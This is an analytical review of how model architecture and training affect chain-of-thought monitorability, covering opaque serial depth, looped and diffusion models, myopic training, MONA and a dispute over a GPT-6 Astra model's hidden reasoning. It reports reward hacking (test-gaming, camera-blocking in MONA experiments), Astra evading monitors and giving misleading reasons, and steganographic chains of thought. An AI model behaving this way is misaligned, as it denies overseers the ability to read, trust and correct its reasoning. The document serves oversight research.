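A looped transformer that runs 32 layers twice has a similar NLS depth to a transformer that runs 64 layers once. This agrees with *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post about the reported design of GPT-6 Astra, which argues that looping makes a model no harder to monitor than a model of the same depth built from separate layers.

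Looping a block of layers deepens a model as much as adding separate blocks would, but improves its predictions less. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) reports on models that ran a block one, two, four or eight times. Running a block r times lowered the loss about as much as r<sup>0.46</sup> separate blocks would, so four runs were equivalent to about 1.9 blocks. A model with 410 million parameters and four loops predicted text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary model with a billion. Loss on ordinary text may understate how much loops help with problems that have many successive stages, which matter most for monitoring.

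Looping can also remove the limit on depth, depending on which results the network stores. Suppose the network makes ten passes per token but saves memory by keeping results from only five, so that the sixth pass overwrites what the first one stored. At the next token, the first pass then reads what the sixth pass stored at the previous token. Each token can therefore lengthen the chain of unwritten computation by about five passes, even though no token gets more than ten. Sheffield and colleagues note that depth in such a design grows in proportion to the number of tokens. If a company discloses only the number of loops, outsiders therefore can't calculate the depth.

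### Slow growth in open models

Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in text with an NLS depth above 17,000. They would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Developers have mostly increased serial computation by having models write more, which leaves the opaque depth unchanged.

In open models, depth has risen roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters that a model uses per token. Under a standard rule for training efficiently, that number grows as the square root of training computation, so depth grows as the eighth root. If training computation increases fivefold each year, as it has in the past, depth increases by a factor of

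5<sup>1/8</sup> ≈ 1.22

per year and doubles every three to four years. Running every layer four times would add about seven years of this growth at once.

Kimi-K3 is one of two Chinese models that are deeper than their number of layers suggests. It uses a form of attention that carries a running state along the text. Software normally updates this state one token at a time, but a circuit can compute the same function largely in parallel, so the depth rises moderately rather than in proportion to the length of the text. Sheffield and colleagues find this increase somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from stacked layers.

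They attribute the figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a flaw in their definition. Each of the model's 61 layers twice performs a series of small normalizing operations, which adds 2 × 61 × 100 = 12,200 to its depth. Each series works on only 16 numbers and uses nothing the network has learned, so it can't contain dangerous reasoning. A limit on NLS depth would therefore need exceptions, and someone would have to decide which to allow. A better measure might give more weight to paths that involve more computation.

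### DiffusionGemma and intermediate text

The limit that depth places on unwritten reasoning can depend heavily on what counts as readable, as Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, released in June 2026, shows. The model starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 rounds, rather than writing from left to right, and then moves on to the next block. Between rounds it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the candidate tokens according to their probability.

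If people cannot read these blends, the longest unread path runs through all 48 rounds, and Engels and colleagues calculate its depth as 608,016. That is 28.6 times the depth of Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model that DiffusionGemma is based on. If people can read the blends, the path ends after one round and its depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the ordinary model. The higher figure is a worst case, since DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds.

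To find out which figure is more appropriate, the researchers reduced each blend to the tokens with a probability of at least 3%. With only these tokens, DiffusionGemma did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and programming. They then compared the remaining tokens with the finished text for 800 user prompts. Even in the first rounds, more than 85% of the tokens matched or resembled a word at or near the same place in the final text. So the blends consist mostly of guesses about the coming words.

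Automated monitors also detected hints, biases and other influences about equally well in the two models. But DiffusionGemma's answers in these tests spanned many blocks, which it writes in order, much as an ordinary model writes tokens. The tests might therefore have missed a loss of monitorability within a single block.

A monitor that reads only the finished text could miss a value the model needed for its calculation. In one example, the researchers asked for a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some runs, DiffusionGemma first wrote the 3, used it to compute later terms and only then replaced it with "Gold".

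Sheffield and colleagues classify DiffusionGemma as having high NLS depth, whatever such tests find. Their rule would exclude even the reduced blends, because a weighted mixture of several tokens has no counterpart in human text. The higher figure is the safer guide for a developer deciding whether to build a model of this kind, since Engels and colleagues warn that different training could make the blends unreadable. Their experiments are good evidence that the lower figure applies to DiffusionGemma itself, provided that the monitor sees the intermediate tokens.

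### Depth as a safety limit

The main advantage of a depth limit is that developers can apply it before they have trained a dangerous model. To calculate NLS depth, they need only the model's design, the training plan and how they intend to run it. They don't have to find the best prompt or work out whether the model is deliberately underperforming. Outsiders can check the NLS depth of an open model from its published design, but for a closed model they depend on what the company discloses.

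The limit is also very loose. In the path-finding tests in *The Depth Ceiling*, adding layers to a small network did not get it past three stages of planning, although a graded curriculum has taken other small networks to at least 15. Larger models trained only on problems with six, seven or eight stages never did better than guessing, but models trained on five-stage problems could then solve some with eight. The larger models' design therefore allowed some eight-stage planning, even when their training did not produce it.

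Unwritten reasoning can therefore increase while the reported depth stays the same. Some researchers train models to do several steps of a written chain of thought within one forward pass. Sheffield and colleagues confirm that this doesn't change NLS depth, because the network keeps the same layers and tokens. This training can still make a model harder to monitor, because steps that used to appear in the text no longer do, and only no-CoT tests would reveal the change.

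Depth also doesn't measure parallel work. A network can compare a thousand options at once without being any deeper than one that considers a single option. This matters especially for groups of models that send each other hidden states instead of text. Such a group may be no deeper than a single recurrent model but do far more unread computation. Sheffield and colleagues suggest tracking the total computation in any such group as well. Redwood Research, in a companion proposal on disclosure, calls depth an incomplete proxy for this kind of communication.

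A depth limit would help designs that need small steps much more than designs that need humanlike ones. For example, the chess network Leela sometimes passes over a forced checkmate it has already found, and nobody could tell this from the network's depth. A depth limit also doesn't restrict how far ahead in the text a model plans, because keeping a planned rhyme available until the end of a line requires no extra depth.

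## Enforcing a limit: training, architecture and public commitments

Capping a network's depth doesn't shorten its planning horizon, so developers who want a shorter one have to change what training rewards or edit the trained network's activations. Other measures leave the horizon alone and limit how much work the network can do without writing it out for people to read. All of these measures have drawbacks, and several ways of making models more capable lengthen the horizon or increase the amount of unread work.

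### Training that ignores later words

Ordinary pretraining gives a network a reason to prepare for later words. If it predicts the tenth word badly, training adjusts the computation at the tenth word and also, through attention, the computation at the nine words before it, so that they supply something more useful next time. Write θ<sub>i</sub> for the parameters as the network uses them at position i, and L<sub>j</sub> for the loss at position j. The ordinary update follows the sum

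Σ<sub>j</sub> Σ<sub>i≤j</sub> ∂L<sub>j</sub>/∂θ<sub>i</sub>.

The terms in which i is smaller than j reward an earlier computation for helping at a later position. Myopic training drops those terms and keeps only

Σ<sub>j</sub> ∂L<sub>j</sub>/∂θ<sub>j</sub>.

The network can still read what it computed earlier, but nothing rewards the earlier computation for being useful later.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) devised this method in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* to find out why activations often contain information about later words. They consider two possible explanations. In pre-caching, the network computes something at one position only because it will be useful at a later one. In breadcrumbs, whatever helps with the present word also happens to help with later ones. Myopic training removes the incentive for pre-caching but does not affect breadcrumbs.

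Ordinary training produced clear pre-caching on an artificial task that rewards computing values before they are needed, and myopic training did worse. A model the size of GPT-2 small lost little performance from myopic training on natural language, so breadcrumbs explained most of the information it carried about later words, but larger models lost more. The models tested were small even in 2024, so the results don't show how much performance a leading model would lose from myopic training today, though it would probably lose more than they did.

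Myopic training would also leave much planning in place. A representation of "accountant" helps the network choose "an", so the loss on "an" alone is enough to reinforce it. Similarly, "rabbit" helped Claude 3.5 Haiku choose "like". Myopic training would remove the incentive to store a rhyme at the line break if the rhyme doesn't help predict the first word of the new line. But the network could recompute the rhyme at each later word, much as Qwen and Llama keep using the end of the first line.

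Reinforcement learning would then bring back some of the incentive to plan ahead. A reward for a finished answer raises the probability of all the tokens that led to it, including early ones that helped only by preparing for later ones. A developer who wanted a myopic model would have to change this stage of training too.

### MONA and planning across actions

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (January 2025) proposed a form of myopic reinforcement learning for agents in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary RL gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it,

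r<sub>t</sub> + γr<sub>t+1</sub> + γ²r<sub>t+2</sub> + …,

where γ is a discount on later rewards. MONA gives the action credit only for its immediate reward plus a<sub>t</sub>, an overseer's judgment of how good the action looks for the future:

r<sub>t</sub> + a<sub>t</sub>.

The overseer may think far ahead. The agent gains nothing from a long strategy unless the overseer can see the point of each action in it.

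In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed. Ordinary RL taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. MONA did not reward the test-writing step for the program's later success, and the model did not learn to do this. In a simple grid world, an agent with ordinary training learned to block a camera so that it could keep collecting reward, while an agent trained with MONA did not. The drawback of MONA is that an agent can't learn a good strategy from its results if the overseer fails to recognize in advance that the strategy is good.

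An action in the programming experiment is a whole set of tests, which the model writes over many forward passes. MONA doesn't affect how far ahead the network prepares a word while writing them, or how much it works out in a single step. Training still rewards planning within an action, because the reward comes when the action is complete. MONA therefore limits the incentive to plan across actions, which is important for safety but does little to make the model's planning horizon humanlike.

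### Suppressing plans and shrinking the network

Researchers can already suppress a planned word in a trained network. But when they suppressed "rabbit" in Haiku, it planned a line ending in "habit" instead. To stop planning altogether, they would have to find the features for every word the network might be planning and distinguish them from features for words already in the text. Lindsey and colleagues found no features for a planned word in about half of the poems they examined, so they would have had nothing to suppress in those cases.

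Suppression also does damage. In the earlier experiments, it made the correct article less likely and broke a Python program.

A developer could try to build the limit into training by penalizing the network whenever a probe can predict a distant word from its activations. The network could lower this penalty by discarding the information, but it could also do so by storing the information in a form the probe can't read. The plan would then remain, and researchers would have lost a way of finding it.

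Smaller networks planned less in the article experiments, so a developer might use a small network and train it to reason at length in writing. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* judges this unlikely to succeed, because long chains of thought can make up for missing depth but can't supply facts that a small network never learned. The post instead proposes adaptive compute, in which the amount of computation varies and training pushes the model to write out its reasoning where it can. Its results are preliminary.

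Another option is to limit the network's memory by letting each layer attend only to nearby text. A plan could still extend beyond that window, because information can move further with every layer. If each layer can attend to the current token and the seven before it, information in a 26-layer network can travel 7 × 26 = 182 tokens, which is many lines of verse. The model would also be unable to use anything earlier in a long document, and most users would notice that loss before an overseer saw any benefit.

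### Keeping text as the only link between steps

Requiring long reasoning to pass through text is more practical than limiting the planning horizon itself. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that AI developers, all else equal, prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning until interpretability methods can provide similar insight.

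Such a rule lets an agent summarize its earlier work, keep notes and exchange messages with other agents. As long as all of this is in text, Sheffield and colleagues count no additional depth. They would even let a model go back and edit its own reasoning. The rule limits how much unwritten serial work can build up across steps, but it doesn't limit the planning horizon, because the network can reconstruct the same plan from the same text at every step.

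Training on another model's outputs could weaken the rule. Sheffield and colleagues warn that a shallow model might learn skills from a deeper one that it could not have learned on its own, such as hiding messages in its chain of thought. They want companies to disclose when they train shallow models on the outputs of deep ones.

The "all else equal" condition also leaves a large exception, because it may not hold for long. For example, Wang and colleagues' small model did better at school mathematics when hidden states could pass between steps. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, uses the term "monitorability tax" for everything developers give up to keep models monitorable. Everyone might be better off if all developers accepted this tax, but each may fear losing to a competitor that doesn't.

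### Training that rewards looking ahead

Some developers are training networks to look further ahead. In multi-token prediction, the network has to predict several coming tokens from a single hidden state, so training directly rewards it for representing words beyond the next one. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle et al., 2024) reported that a 13-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 12% more problems on one programming benchmark and 17% more on another than a comparable ordinary model. Developers can discard the extra prediction heads after training, which leaves the network as deep as before, so checking it against a depth limit would not reveal the change.

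Latent lookahead training goes further, because the model also does extra computation when it is used. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a 4×4 Sudoku. From its row and column alone, the first blank could be a 1 or a 3. A later blank can only be a 3, so the first must be a 1. A model that fills in the blanks in order has to choose a number for the first before it reaches the blank that determines the answer.

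With latent lookahead, the network pauses at a chosen position and feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input τ times before writing one token. Training teaches the first resulting hidden state to predict the next token of the correct answer, the second to predict the token after it, and so on for τ tokens. The hidden states can all attend to one another, so a later prediction can correct an earlier one. The total loss is the ordinary loss plus the loss on these predictions.

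Noci and colleagues trained two-layer networks from scratch on four kinds of puzzle. For comparison, they trained networks that got the same number of dummy "pause" tokens before answering. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Ordinary training | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| Which of two nodes a graph's root leads to | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
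| Mazes on a 7×7 grid | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

The gains on Sudoku are large, but the gain on mazes may be chance, since it amounts to six more mazes solved out of 200. Adding layers to an ordinary network helped surprisingly little. On the small Sudokus, a network with 32 layers scored 80%, only two points more than one with two layers. Multi-token prediction helped at first, but its benefit leveled off as the number of predicted tokens grew, whereas latent lookahead kept improving.

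The method had much less effect on existing language models. When Noci and colleagues added it to two pretrained models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, results on mathematics and logic were mixed, and overall about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. The models seemed to have trouble learning to look ahead at all. Noci and colleagues suggest introducing the method during pretraining, which would take a lot of compute because each additional hidden state requires another pass through the network.

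Those passes also lengthen the unread computation. For a small Sudoku, τ was 19, so the two-layer network ran about 20 times before it wrote its first digit, equivalent to about 40 layers in sequence. The hidden states are partly readable because each has a particular token as its target. Noci and colleagues converted them into probabilities for the digits and saw the guess for the first blank settle on the right answer. A monitor could do the same, but the training doesn't ensure that these probabilities contain all the information the hidden states pass on.

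### GPT-6 Astra

The dispute over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a company is keeping to a limit. That week *The Information*, a technology publication, reported that part of Astra's network uses recurrent depth, or looping. Kahn (2026) writes in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues called the report alarmist and said the company had limited its use of the technique so that the model's reasoning stayed legible. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later.

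That reply comes close to confirming the report, but it leaves out how many layers Astra repeats and how often. Pachocki's only figure was that the computation depth of OpenAI's present frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This rules out a model that reasons in hidden states for thousands of steps, but outsiders can't work out the actual depth because they don't know GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. At the rate open models have deepened, even a doubling would normally take three or four years.

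OpenAI's own *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a decline in monitorability, with Astra's chain of thought revealing less about misbehavior than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the difference arises because Astra's chains are shorter and often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. When Astra writes at greater length, the gap mostly closes, though in a few tests Astra gave a plausible independent reason for an answer that something else had influenced.

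Astra can also do far more without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured its no-CoT horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, versus 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure. If the 30.9-minute horizon also applied to other work, Astra could complete the 40-minute payroll repair with as few as two visible steps.

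Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed instructions about style or content 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded, mostly on tasks that needed little written reasoning. Monitors given its actions as well as its chain of thought generally did much better than those given only the chain of thought.

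One result supports the original case for monitoring. OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems that it could solve only by reasoning in writing, and told it to work on them secretly during a programming job. A monitor that saw everything caught Astra every time. The need to write out long reasoning therefore still constrains Astra, but on fewer tasks than before.

### Whether looping is to blame

OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. That claim does not cover Astra's ability to solve so much more without writing, and OpenAI's November study found that some architecture changes do raise no-CoT capability. Pachocki attributes the wider decline to other causes, including better pretraining, but he doesn't say how much each one contributed.

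Some evidence supports OpenAI's position. Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, which suggests that training is at least part of the cause. Earlier models had not shown this increase. OpenAI is also fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it.

Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats the architecture as rumor and questions whether looping is related to hidden reasoning. The two need not be connected, since an ordinary network of the same depth could do as much reasoning without writing it out. But looping may still have contributed if it made Astra deeper than OpenAI would otherwise have built it. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear but think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

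OpenAI could settle much of this by training two otherwise similar models, one with repeated layers and one without, and publishing their no-CoT scores. Until it does, the architecture remains a possible cause of the large jump in no-CoT capability, and nobody outside the company can say how much it contributed.

Many critics worried more about what would follow Astra than about Astra itself. Before Pachocki's statement, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the use of recurrent depth "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI models came to attack Hugging Face in July. Several experts told Kahn that other companies might copy the technique and take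 it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Pachocki's factor of two doesn't address this objection, because it describes OpenAI's present models and doesn't commit OpenAI or any other company to a limit on future ones.

### What companies could have to disclose

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Pachocki was a co-author, as Constantin points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out what companies would have to publish for others to check.

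Redwood asks companies to report the opaque serial depth of all their general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This includes internal prototypes, because a bad design is easier to abandon early and outsiders would otherwise learn about it only at release. Pachocki's statement would have been much more useful if it had given the depth as a multiple of an open model's. Companies should also say whether their agents share memories or messages as hidden states.

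An outside evaluator would verify the report, but might not need to see the design. Redwood Research suggests that interviewing employees could be enough if they also had a way to report false statements to the evaluator. This protects trade secrets, but the evaluator has to rely on people who work for the company.

Alongside depth or instead of it, a company could report how much a new method improves a model's ability without a chain of thought compared with its overall ability. A change that improves both about as much as past progress would suggest is less worrying than one that mainly improves unwritten reasoning.

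Redwood also wants third parties to review evidence about monitorability regularly, for example every six months. The reviewers would see the company's unredacted results and run their own experiments. In some of these, they would train a model to avoid detection, because a model might otherwise hide its ability to do so. Each company would publish a policy on which architectures it considers risky and how it weighs performance against monitorability. The proposal sets no maximum depth, so a company could comply fully and still build a model whose reasoning nobody can read, as long as it disclosed this.

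*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers report on the chain of thought itself, using four indicators: whether it reads naturally, whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning, how well monitors detect misbehavior, and how much the chain of thought helps them do so. The paper's audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discloses all four. The paper also asks developers to give third parties access to chains of thought. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend publishing them for everyone, because public attention might push companies to clean up what their models write.

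According to Constantin, companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI file the reports that Korbak and colleagues asked for with the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models. The regulator could learn from a filing that a model has become harder to monitor, but the filing alone would not stop monitoring from getting harder.

OpenAI has made a commitment that comes closer to a limit. It says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain point without new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. OpenAI did not specify that point in the system card, and the commitment would let it go further if it found another kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) already stresses the need to audit alignment by means other than reading the chain of thought.

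A commitment could cover both architecture and measured monitorability. One commenter on *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* ("neuralese" means reasoning in hidden states) argues that monitorability tests alone will make models look safer than they are, and that an agreement on architecture would reduce reliance on the tests and give interpretability research more time. This seems right, because the two kinds of rule fail in different ways. A test can miss an ability that a model has but doesn't show, and a depth limit can miss an ability that training has added without changing the architecture.

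Pachocki wants safety standards to become mandatory for continued development, with auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce them. IAPS considers voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements, and argues that the choice should depend on the size of the monitorability tax, the cost to developers of keeping reasoning readable. If that cost is small, a public promise may hold. But a voluntary agreement probably won't last if hidden reasoning becomes much cheaper or better, because a company that keeps its promise will lose business to one that never made it.

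Outside evaluators also need time and access. AISI could not complete its tests of Astra's monitorability as an agent, and said limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. In some of AISI's long simulated tasks, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing. OpenAI has no plans to let customers switch off Astra's written reasoning, so independent researchers can't repeat the no-CoT measurement that raised the most concern.

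### Whether any measure would enforce a humanlike horizon

| Measure | What it limits | Effect on the planning horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic training | Work done at one word only for the sake of later ones | Leaves plans that help choose the present word |
| MONA | Rewards for strategies that span several actions | None within an action |
| Suppressing features | Particular planned words | Shortens it only where researchers have found the features |
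| Smaller networks | Work per step | Probably shortens it, by an amount nobody can set |
| Text as the only link | Unwritten serial work across steps | None |
| A cap on reported depth | Serial work within a step | None |
| A minimum level of monitorability | Loss of evidence from the written reasoning | None |

Developers could modify myopic training to make it closer to an adjustable limit. Ordinary training keeps the terms for all later positions, while myopic training drops them all. An intermediate version would keep only the terms in which j − i is at most k, so training would reward a computation only for helping with the next k tokens. Setting k to five or six would cover roughly the phrase that people often prepare before they speak.

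Even this would not make the horizon humanlike. The network could still represent a word 20 tokens ahead whenever that helped it predict the current one. A fixed k also wouldn't match real speakers, who prepare less in advance when they are rushed.

Enforcement would be harder still. An auditor can check a depth figure against a design document, but checking a planning horizon would require changing a model's activations on many kinds of text, repeating the work after each round of training, and having people do the same tasks for comparison. For a closed model, only the developer could provide the necessary access.
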